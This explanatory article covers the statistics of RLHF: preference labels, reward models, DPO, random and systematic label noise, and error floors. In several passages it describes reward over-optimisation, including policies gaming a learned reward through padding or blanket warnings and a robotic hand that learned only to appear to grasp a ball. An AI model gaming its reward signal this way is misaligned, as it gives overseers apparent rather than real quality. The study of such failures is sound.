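# How the quantity and quality of human preference labels limit error reduction in fine-tuned models

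## How human comparisons train a model, and which errors can remain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, to produce responses that people prefer. Developers show people pairs of responses, record which one in each pair they judge better, and adjust the model to produce more responses like those people chose. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), was an early landmark. Automatic checkers can also mark many answers in mathematics and code, and other language models now supply some of the judgements. But checkers capture only a narrow kind of quality, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics behind the method, that RLHF remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent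 tasks.

Those judgements are expensive. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey, puts a smaller contract for such data at about $500,000. People also make mistakes and disagree with one another. How far their judgements can reduce a model's errors, and whether those errors level off above zero, depends on how training uses each judgement.

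### From one label to a reward model

A *preference label* records which of two responses to the same prompt a labeller judged better. The pair with its label is a *comparison*. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The labeller preferred GPT-4's response.

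That label carries very little information. GPT-4's response correctly named Ramaphosa, since Zuma left office in 2018, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label does not record which of these differences led the labeller to prefer it. A labeller who cares about truth and one who likes long answers could both have given the same label. Only other comparisons, such as one between a long wrong answer and a short correct one, can distinguish them.

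To learn from many such labels, developers usually assume that each response has a hidden reward, a number for how good it is, and that the gap between two rewards sets the chance of each choice. This is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

When two responses have equal rewards, each wins half the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance of winning, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding ten to both rewards leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can reveal only the differences between rewards.

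A *reward model* estimates these hidden numbers. It is typically a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single score. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small on average over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred response 2 points below, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is about seven times as strong.

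The same arithmetic applies when labels are wrong. Suppose response A is truly better in every pair of a large, similar set, and labellers choose B by mistake in 12% of them. Each wrong label pushes the scores strongly towards the wrong ordering, but right labels outnumber wrong ones, and the two effects balance when A scores 2 points higher than B. The mistakes shrink the gap but don't reverse it. If 60% of the labels favour B instead, because B has a flaw that labellers find appealing and don't recognise, the effects balance when B scores about 0.4 points higher than A. Collecting more labels from the same people then reinforces the wrong ordering.

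### From the reward model to the policy

The language model that developers are fine-tuning is the *policy*: a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. Policy training uses the reward model in place of a person and maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The *KL divergence* measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, and a policy that drifts far from the starting model can find bad responses that score well.

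The exact solution to this objective is a policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 7 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Errors in the reward are exponentiated too, so at β = 0.1, overrating a response by 0.2 points multiplies its odds by about 7. Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), approaches the solution in small steps.

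Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned that solution round. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the policy: it equals β times the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

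loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of preferred response − log-ratio of rejected response])

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Each update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger where the policy's implied ranking contradicts the label. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption, and wrong labels distort the policy in much the same way as they distort a reward model.

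*Best-of-N* draws N responses from the policy, without training it, and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly used N = 16 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper on Anthropic's early assistants. A larger N raises the chance of drawing an excellent response, but also of drawing one that the reward model badly overrates.

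### Where the remaining error comes from

*Residual error* is the error that remains after fine-tuning, measured against what the developers wanted the labels to capture. That target needs to be stated because it is not always obvious. It is clear when the question is a president's name, but less clear when the question is whether a joke is offensive. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites research in which labellers' disagreement about offensiveness often reflects several legitimate readings rather than mistakes. Liu and colleagues make the related point that someone must decide whether the target is an average preference, a subgroup's or an individual's before anyone can measure error against it.

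Once there is a target, residual error can come from six places. The examples in the table are invented variations on the president prompt.

| Source | What it could look like | Do more labels reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | The reward model has seen three comparisons about heads of state and in effect guesses | Yes |
| Random label error | A labeller clicks on the wrong response | Yes, because independent slips average out, but it takes more labels |
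| Systematic label error | Most labellers wrongly remember Zuma as the current president | No, if the same people label in the same way |
| Situations the labels do not cover | No comparison involves an office that has recently changed hands | Only if the new labels cover such cases |
| A model too weak to learn the distinction | The reward model has no usable information about who holds the office | No |
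| Over-optimisation | The policy attaches a warning about outdated facts to every answer, because warnings raise the score | Partly, and best with labels on the policy's new responses |

Bai and colleagues give a clear case of systematic label error. They told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses that contained dead web links. Another hundred thousand labels from the same process would train the model more strongly to favor links, whether or not they work.

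Systematic labelling errors can also reduce accuracy more than the same number of random ones. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a small model to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they replaced 20% of the training labels with other options at random. It fell by 7.4 points when they replaced the same share with the options that the model already tended to confuse with the right ones. These results come from single runs on labels written by a language model, and Khan and Misri note that their way of picking the confusable options may exaggerate the gap. The experiment also differs from preference labelling, where each label has only one wrong value. Errors in comparisons are systematic when labellers tend to get certain kinds of pairs wrong, such as those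 in which the worse response is longer.

It is often hard to tell which source of error produced a given failure. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other described the Electoral College fluently but with false numbers (270 electors in all and 250 votes to win, where the true figures are 538 and 270), and the reward model scored it far higher. They attribute this to the training comparisons, which contained only text from models, whereas people had written both of these answers. But crowdworkers who rarely check facts could have taught the reward model the same mistake. Including a wider range of text in the comparisons would fix the first problem, while fixing the second would require giving labellers time and tools to check facts.

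Correct labels can also leave gaps in coverage. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternative shown. If both responses name the wrong president, a careful labeller will pick the more helpful one, and the policy still has no example of the right name. This is one reason to collect comparisons on the current model's own responses, which show labellers the mistakes it makes now.

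*Over-optimisation* means raising the reward model's score until true quality stops improving or falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the learned reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious quantity, such as length. The two may rise together in the training comparisons, in which case the reward model predicts labels well. Policy training then raises the sum, and the easiest way may be to raise only the spurious part. In the paper's small example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. Collecting more comparisons like the original ones improves the reward model where it was already fairly good. Bai and colleagues instead updated their reward models and policies roughly every week, using labels on the newest policies' responses.

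Some residual error does not come from the labels, so better labels would not reduce it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates out a sampling error that arises because policy training uses a limited number of prompts and sampled responses to each. InstructGPT's policy training, for example, used 31,000 prompts without human labels. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) also counts optimisation error, the shortfall when training fails to reach the best policy available to it.

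### How error falls as labels accumulate

Researchers often summarise the combined effect of these sources with a curve:

error = floor + c × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and the *error floor* is the error that remains no matter how many labels of the same kind are added. The constant c sets the initial amount of reducible error, and b sets how quickly it shrinks. Random label error mostly raises c, while systematic label error, missing coverage and a weak model raise the floor.

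With made-up values of 5% for the floor, 200 percentage points for c and 0.5 for b, the curve runs as follows.

| Comparisons | Reducible error (points) | Total error | New comparisons per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 25% | |
| 400 | 10 | 15% | 30 |
| 1,600 | 5 | 10% | 240 |
| 6,400 | 2.5 | 7.5% | 1,920 |
| 25,600 | 1.25 | 6.25% | 15,360 |
| 102,400 | 0.63 | 5.63% | 122,880 |

Each fourfold increase in comparisons halves the reducible error and leaves the 5% floor unchanged. By the last row, gaining a point of accuracy takes about four thousand times as many comparisons as it did at the start. A team that could lower the floor by one point through clearer instructions would gain more than it did from its last 76,800 comparisons. If the exponent b is 0.25, halving the reducible error takes sixteen times as many comparisons.

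Counting n takes some care, because comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily and carry less information than the same number from different prompts. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled these comparisons together as if they were separate data.

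The error floor is also hard to estimate from real data. Khan and Misri fitted this curve to their own results, in which accuracy rose from 74.3% with 143 training examples to 86.9% with 2,818. Accuracy did not improve between the last two sizes, 2,108 and 2,818 examples, which looks like a floor. Yet the best fit put the eventual accuracy at 99.9%, which implies an error floor near zero, and curves forced to level off at 94%, 96% or 98% fitted almost as well. Khan and Misri reject the 99.9% estimate because a second labelling model disagreed with 3.5% of their test labels. A fitted curve is a fair guide to the gain from the next few hundred labels, but it does not reliably show where improvement ends, and it does not identify the cause. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that such scaling laws may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism.

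### True accuracy and measured accuracy

Researchers usually score a reward model by how often it picks the response that a labeller picked, on comparisons held back from training. Those test labels contain mistakes too. Suppose a fraction e of them is wrong at random, and the model picks the truly better response with probability a. It scores a point when it is right and the label is right, and also when both are wrong:

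measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.25, this gives 0.7125 + 0.0125, or 72.5%. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore appears to be wrong 27.5% of the time, and even a perfect model would score only 75%.

Anyone who knows e, the rate of wrong labels, can solve the formula for the model's accuracy: a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). But the result is sensitive to e. If the measured accuracy is 72.5%, the model's accuracy is 95% when 25% of the labels are wrong and 87.5% when 20% are wrong.

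A reward model can match labellers' preferences about as often as labellers match each other and still score below the maximum possible, as InstructGPT's figures show. Its reward models matched the preferences of their training labellers 72.4% of the time, and those labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each errs independently, 72.6% agreement implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time. A perfect model would then match a labeller's preferences about 84% of the time. The reward models' true accuracy would be about 83%, roughly that of a single labeller, which leaves about one pair in six ranked wrongly.

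All of this assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the test labels. When the two tend to be wrong in the same way, the measured score overstates the model's accuracy. *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a model that detects when a telephone speaker has finished a turn, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are correct and warns that a score much above that would mean the model was agreeing with labeller errors. In the extreme case, if labellers are wrong on a quarter of pairs and a reward model reproduces all their choices, it scores 100% against their labels but its true accuracy is 75%.

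## What statistical theory says about the number of comparisons and their errors

Statisticians have used assumptions about how labellers choose to derive the size of b in the learning curve error = floor + c × n^(−b), and how much labelling mistakes raise c or the floor. Their results give rates, such as how many times more labels it takes to halve the error. They rarely give a usable estimate of the total number of labels needed, because most of the bounds contain constants whose values are unknown.

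### Why halving the error takes four times the labels

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses a simplified reward model. It describes each response by d numbers, called *features*, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. In a language model, the features could be the inputs to the last layer, of which some Llama models have 4,096. The analysis also assumes that labellers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Training estimates only the d weights, by minimising the usual reward-model loss.

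With high probability, the error of that estimate is at most

constant × √(d / n)

Error here means the typical mistake in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the pairs that labellers compared. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound, which corresponds to b = 0.5. If the number of features doubles, keeping the same bound requires twice as many comparisons. With 4,096 features, √(d/n) is 0.2 at 102,400 comparisons and 0.1 at 409,600.

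The constant grows when the rewards are far apart. A response that is 5 points better than another wins 99.3% of the time, and one that is 7 points better wins 99.9% of the time. Telling those two cases apart takes a large number of labels, so lopsided comparisons show which response is better but provide little information about how much better it is.

### How a good estimate can produce a bad policy

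An estimate can be accurate on the pairs that labellers compared and still lead to a bad choice. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example that has four responses and two features that matter. The version below uses their numbers with invented feature names.

| Response | Fabricated quotation (−1) | Friendly tone (+0.1) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1 |
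| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

Suppose every comparison in the dataset is between A and B, except for one between B and C. The many comparisons of A and B give a precise estimate of the value of a friendly tone, but the reward model learns about fabrication only from the single comparison of B and C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller has a 27% chance of preferring B, which contains a fabricated quotation. When that happens, the estimated effect of fabrication on reward is positive. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response then picks one with a fabricated quotation, which is at least one point worse than D, the best response.

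The average loss in this example stays above 0.1 no matter how large n gets, because every additional comparison is between A and B. Held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem, because nearly all of them would also be between A and B.

The remedy is a cautious algorithm that considers all the weights that fit the data about as well as the best-fitting ones. It scores each policy by its worst result across those weights and chooses the policy with the highest score. In the example, one label leaves the value of fabrication very uncertain, so A and B score very low. The value of D depends only on tone, which can be estimated well from the data, so the algorithm picks D.

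Caution works only if the comparisons have *coverage*, meaning that they give enough information about the features of the best responses. They need not cover bad responses, because the algorithm avoids those whose estimated rewards are too uncertain. With coverage, the cautious policy's loss shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

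Computing worst cases over a large neural network is rarely practical. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in policy training has a similar effect, since it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that with this penalty the plain estimate is enough, provided the comparisons cover the starting model's responses. The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best policy then grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so halving the shortfall takes twice as many comparisons rather than four times as many.

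In this result, however, the "best policy" is the best one under the penalty, and its reward may be well below the highest available. The bound also contains the factor 6η × exp(2η + 1), where η is 1/β and rewards run from 0 to 1. This factor is about 120 at β = 1 and about 80 billion at β = 0.1. The guarantee is therefore informative only when the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy very close to the starting policy.

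### Clear winners and near-ties

The square-root rate describes the worst case. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, kept the linear reward and the Bradley-Terry choices but looked at a fixed problem, in which one response to each prompt beats all the others by a definite gap. The average loss of their algorithm eventually falls as

exp(−n / (constant × H))

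where H measures how hard the problem is. It grows as the gap narrows, in proportion to 1/gap². The loss falls this fast because an imprecise estimate costs nothing so long as the best response still comes out on top. Chen and Tan also prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on H, apart from the constant.

If the rewards of two responses differ by 1, labellers choose the better response 73% of the time, and the chance that half or more of n labels favour the worse one is below exp(−0.12n). With 50 labels, that chance is under 0.25%. If the rewards differ by 0.1, labellers choose the better response only 52.5% of the time, and guaranteeing the same limit takes about 4,800 labels.

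Both rates can be true at once because the worst case always includes a gap too small for the labels to detect reliably. With n labels, such a gap is roughly 1/√n, and choosing wrongly loses about that much. For a request with many good answers, such as a poem, most of the remaining mistakes will be between nearly equal responses and will do little harm. The exponential rate is more relevant when one response is plainly unacceptable and labellers can see this.

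A large margin between responses doesn't help if nothing links them. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) credits Pukdee and colleagues with showing that the number of labels needed depends on both the margin and the connectivity of the comparisons. A reward model can rank two responses that no one compared directly if a chain of other comparisons connects them, or if they share features with responses that people did compare. Chen and Tan prove that without any such link, no algorithm can bring the loss to zero on every problem that fits the data, no matter how many labels there are.

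### What random label error costs

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some inconsistency, since it lets people sometimes choose the response with the lower reward. Now add slips on top of that. Suppose a labeller who is paying attention would choose A with probability p, and a fraction e of all labels then flips at random. The recorded share for A becomes

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2)

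The flips shrink the distance from an even split by a factor of 1 − 2e. The sampling error in the recorded share hardly changes. It is about 1/(2√n), as in an opinion poll, so detecting a signal half as large takes four times as many labels. In general, random errors multiply the number of labels needed by

1 / (1 − 2e)²

| Random error rate | How a true 60% preference looks in the data | Labels needed for each error-free label |
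|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 1 |
| 10% | 58% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 55% | 4 |
| 40% | 52% | 25 |
| 45% | 51% | 100 |

The number of labels needed rises increasingly fast as the error rate approaches 50%. At the error rate of about 16% implied by InstructGPT's agreement figures, it would be about 2.2 times the number needed with error-free labels. Better instructions that cut the error rate from 25% to 10% would help as much as collecting 2.6 times as many labels. At 50%, the labels are random, so no number of them is enough.

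The rule is accurate for close pairs, but for lopsided ones it understates how many labels are needed to measure the size of the preference. If attentive labellers would choose A 95% of the time, labels with a 25% error rate must be about 17 times as numerous as error-free ones to measure that share equally precisely, because error-free labels would be almost unanimous. This is less worrying in absolute terms, since it takes few labels to establish only that A is better.

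Random errors also shrink the reward gaps that ordinary training learns, at 25% error from 2 points to 0.8. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this by changing the loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the label as given − e × loss on the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over right and wrong labels, the terms for the reversed label cancel and what remains is the loss that error-free labels would have given. The correction removes the distortion but can't restore the lost information. The error bound for the corrected method is proportional to

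1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

To keep this constant, n must grow by 1/(1 − 2e)², the same multiplier as in the simple calculation.

The proof assumes that the flip rate is known, below 50% and the same for every pair. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues propose tuning the rate on held-out data. The proof also assumes that the starting model's responses cover the relevant features. For a full neural network, the bound includes an extra term that does not shrink to zero as the number of labels grows.

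They tested the method by training GPT-2 large, an early language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, and they flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, ordinary DPO earned an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version and DPO on clean labels both earned 0.99. The task suited the method well because every flip was random and the team had removed pairs with nearly equal scores.

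*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that learning still followed the trend its theory predicts, though with a slightly looser fit, when random error changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels.

### Three votes on one comparison, or one vote on three

A team worried about mistakes might ask several people to label each comparison and keep the majority choice. With three votes and 25% error, the majority is wrong when two or three of the labellers slip:

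3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 15.6%

Collecting three votes per comparison clearly improves label quality, but it uses votes inefficiently. At 15.6% error, matching one error-free label takes 2.1 comparisons of three votes each, or about 6.3 votes, while 4 votes are enough if each goes to a new comparison.

| Votes per comparison | Majority is wrong | Comparisons per error-free label | Votes per error-free label |
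|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 15.6% | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 10.4% | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 4.9% | 1.2 | 11.1 |

Part of the waste comes from discarding the margin, since a 3–0 vote is stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote. A training method that used the margin would need about 5.8 votes. The rest of the waste is unavoidable, because the second and third votes can only confirm or correct the first vote on the same pair, while a new comparison also adds information about other responses.

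*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support for using a variety of prompts. It studies numerical ratings of several responses to each prompt. For a finite set of candidate reward models, one term in its error bounds shrinks only as the number of prompts grows, however many responses each prompt has.

Collecting several votes on each comparison is more economical when votes are not the main expense. The table shows that three votes per comparison roughly halve the number of comparisons needed, so three votes each is cheaper if preparing a new comparison costs more than about 1.25 times as much as a vote. That could easily happen when an expert has to write each prompt, or when only a few hundred realistic examples of some dangerous request exist.

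Collecting several votes per comparison also helps in test sets, because wrong test labels cap the score that even a perfect reward model can reach. If 25% of votes are wrong at random, taking the majority of nine votes per comparison would raise that cap from 75% to 95%, making it much easier to tell a good model from an excellent one.

Having several people label the same comparisons also helps identify bad labellers. If no two people label the same comparison, someone who clicks at random is hard to tell from someone with unusual taste. A small shared set shows who disagrees with everyone else and gives a rough estimate of e, which is an input to the corrected DPO loss.

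### Why systematic error is different

All of this arithmetic assumes that each label has the same chance of being wrong. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines a flip rate for each comparison x, the probability that its recorded label differs from the true one. With uniform noise, the rate is the same for all comparisons. Otherwise it depends on what is being compared. It matters most whether the rate exceeds 50% for any comparison, because more labels for that comparison then reinforce the wrong ordering.

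Suppose that in 10% of comparisons the longer response is worse, but four in five labellers choose it because its padding looks like thoroughness. In the other 90%, labellers make random errors 5% of the time. The overall error rate is 12.5%. If all the errors were random, this would be a mild problem, because 1.8 times as many labels would make up for it.

More labels would not reduce the error on these misleading pairs. Suppose a reward model can recognise them and learns whatever most labellers chose. With no labels on such pairs, it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. After three such labels it is wrong with probability 90%, and after nine with probability 98%. Its accuracy on the other comparisons keeps improving, so total error still falls, which hides the problem, but it levels off at 10%.

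Methods designed for random error make this worse. Taking the majority of three votes per comparison raises the share of wrong labels among the misleading pairs from 80% to 90%. The corrected DPO loss, when set to assume that 12.5% of labels are flipped, treats some of the 20% of votes for the better response as noise and lowers the estimate of its true support to 10%.

These errors may also affect how the model scores other comparisons. If a reward model has a single weight for length, labels from pairs where length misled the labellers raise that weight for every pair, including those where labellers judged length sensibly.

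### A guarantee under noisy labels, and a test of it

The bound for robust DPO requires changing the loss. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, asked how much random error ordinary methods, including standard DPO, can tolerate. They studied training that stops after a limited number of steps, as fine-tuning usually does, whereas most theory assumes training runs until the loss can fall no further.

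The setting has two kinds of prompt, "positive" and "negative", and two possible answers, one right for each kind. The model represents each prompt as an *embedding*, a list of d numbers that can be pictured as a direction in space. The embeddings of each kind of prompt cluster around their own central direction. The number γ measures how tight the clusters are, and φ is half the angle between the two central directions. Each of the N training labels has an independent probability e of being flipped.

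The theorem applies when

e ≤ 1/2 − constant × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

If the clusters are also far enough apart and training stops early enough, the share of new prompts on which the model prefers the wrong answer is, with high probability, at most

constant × exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

The second formula does not include the noise rate. Below the threshold, random errors do not raise the guaranteed error, because the average embedding of each labelled group still points in nearly the right direction. More data moves the threshold closer to 50%. Solved for N, the condition requires N to grow at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), apart from logarithmic factors, so the multiplier for random error appears here too.

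The error depends heavily on how tight the clusters are. With 512 dimensions, the exponent in the second formula is about −34 when γ is 1, which makes the error negligible, but only about −0.75 when γ is 1/8, in which case the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

The theorem's formal conditions are far too strict to set a label budget. They require cos φ to be below γ/(5(γ + 2)), which is always less than 1/5, so tan φ must exceed 4.9. They also require tan φ to be at most √(log N), so log N must be above 24, which means more than 26 billion comparisons. The theorem is more useful for explaining what makes data robust to noise, and the experiments show that this robustness appears at much smaller dataset sizes.

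In their first experiments, Im and Li sampled artificial embeddings that matched their assumptions and trained on 200 to 2,000 examples. At low noise rates, accuracy fell slowly as noise increased, and even more slowly with tighter clusters or more examples.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that do or do not fit a given trait. They compared a desire to remove safety precautions with a willingness to make "acausal trades", which are deals with agents one cannot contact or influence. The distance between the average embeddings of fitting and non-fitting statements was 5.1 for the first trait and 18.3 for the second. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels in steps of five percentage points, trained with DPO and two related methods, and averaged the results over ten runs.

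As predicted, accuracy held up to higher noise rates on the better-separated trait and began to decline steadily much sooner on the safety-precautions trait. A smaller Llama model separated the statements less well and was the least robust to noise, while a version of the 8B model already trained to follow instructions was the most robust. The same label quality can therefore be adequate for one behaviour or model and inadequate for another. Im and Li suggest measuring the separation before training as an easy way to check for sensitivity to label noise.

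The test is closer to the theorem's setting than to ordinary preference labelling. The model learned to classify short statements with one of two fixed answers, whereas RLHF labellers usually compare two long responses that differ in many ways. The labels were also flipped independently of the statements' content. Im and Li say their result should extend to labels with different flip rates if e is the average rate. That is plausible when the rates are unrelated to the embeddings. If labellers mostly err on one recognisable group of examples, those errors shift the average embedding in a consistent direction, and the average rate no longer describes the harm.

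### Where real labelling departs from the assumptions

The results for linear rewards assume that the features are fixed in advance and that some weighting of them reproduces the true reward. Developers usually train the whole reward model, so its features change with the labels. If the final features omit something that matters, such as whether a citation is real, the estimate converges to the best approximation those features allow, and the remaining error becomes part of the error floor.

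The theorems also assume a single true reward. If annotators split 60–40 on a pair because of a stable difference in taste, the Bradley-Terry model still treats the split as a modest reward gap that everyone shares. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the split more precise.

Labels are seldom independent, because one person may supply thousands of them and bring the same habits to each. Suppose the number of points that labellers award for each extra paragraph varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average for a random team of 20 will typically differ from the population average by about 0.07 points. Only adding labellers would reduce this error, which is the same whether the team labels ten thousand comparisons or a million.

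Labellers' attention also varies, and the number of labels does not reflect this. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a labeller's choice as depending on the reward gap multiplied by their attention. A nearly even vote could then mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better but the labellers did not read closely enough to notice. When two responses are close in quality, the information in a label is roughly proportional to the square of the labeller's attention, so a hundred labels given at a fifth of full attention carry about as much information as four given at full attention.

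## Experiments in which a model stands in for the human labeller

Only experiments can show whether real language models follow the rates that theory predicts, and experiments with human labellers are expensive. Researchers have to train many reward models, each on a different number of comparisons, and then collect more judgements to evaluate each resulting policy. Measuring one policy's win rate to within a percentage point takes about 9,600 judgements.

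Many researchers replace the human labeller with a fixed reward model, called a *simulated labeller* or gold reward model. This model picks the better response in each pair, and they treat its scores as the truth.

### What a simulated labeller provides and what it leaves out

A simulated labeller can produce hundreds of thousands of labels for the price of running a model. It can also score every response a policy produces, so researchers don't have to estimate true quality from a small set of fallible test labels. Researchers can add random label error at a known rate and keep everything else the same.

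The drawback is that the experiment's "truth" is only another model's score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) include an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, though they don't comment on this aspect of it. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", their simulated labeller gave the response "A sponge" a score of 0.48. It gave 0.55 to a response about potholes, which called them "a structural vulnerability", so the experiment counted that response as the better answer.

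Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments' main omission is the gap between labels and what people actually want. They cite a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. People can make the same mistake repeatedly, but a simulated labeller's biases never count as errors, because the experiment defines its choices as correct. Reward models may also resemble one another more than they resemble people, which would make a simulated labeller's preferences unusually easy to learn. Results from these experiments are therefore closer to a best case, in which labels match the target apart from random error.

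### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used InstructGPT's reward model as the simulated labeller. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, always choosing the response with the higher score. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each reward model, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and tracked the simulated labeller's score as the policy moved away from the starting model.

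True reward rose at first and later fell, while the trained reward model's score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-N: true reward = d × (rise − fall × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (rise − fall × log d)

The coefficients "rise" and "fall" depend on the reward model. With made-up values of 1 for "rise" and 0.2 for "fall", best-of-N does best at d = 2.5 (a KL divergence of 6.25) and has lost its whole gain by d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

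Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the training comparisons, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Random errors in the reward model would not explain the fall. If the model's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher score would still raise the true reward, but by less than it raised the score.

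A KL penalty did not prevent the fall in true reward in their experiments. At any given distance from the starting model, true reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Larger reward models had smaller "fall" coefficients, and the trend was smooth enough to predict the peak reward for a given size. More comparisons gave higher true reward and less over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the coefficients changed with the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

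Repeating the same labels barely helped. A reward model that always guesses 50–50 has a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

True quality also rises and then falls in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

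### A limit on what a given number of comparisons can achieve

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, three researchers at MIT derive the rule for data size that was missing in 2022. Their theory starts with a large collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. Each prompt makes some of these responses relevant. A policy sees the labelled comparisons and then picks one relevant response. Its average gain over the starting policy is at most

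gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The symbols have these meanings:

- σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, so it measures how much responses differ in quality.
- K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the new policy may have.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the probability that any given response is relevant to a prompt. It is a rough stand-in for how well labels collected on some prompts carry over to others.

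The formula takes the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM), so either too little optimisation or too little data can limit how much the policy improves.

The proof handles the two limits separately. The starting policy picks responses without regard to their true rewards, so the rewards of the responses it picks follow the original normal distribution. Raising the average of a normal distribution by s standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least s²/2. A KL divergence of K therefore allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations.

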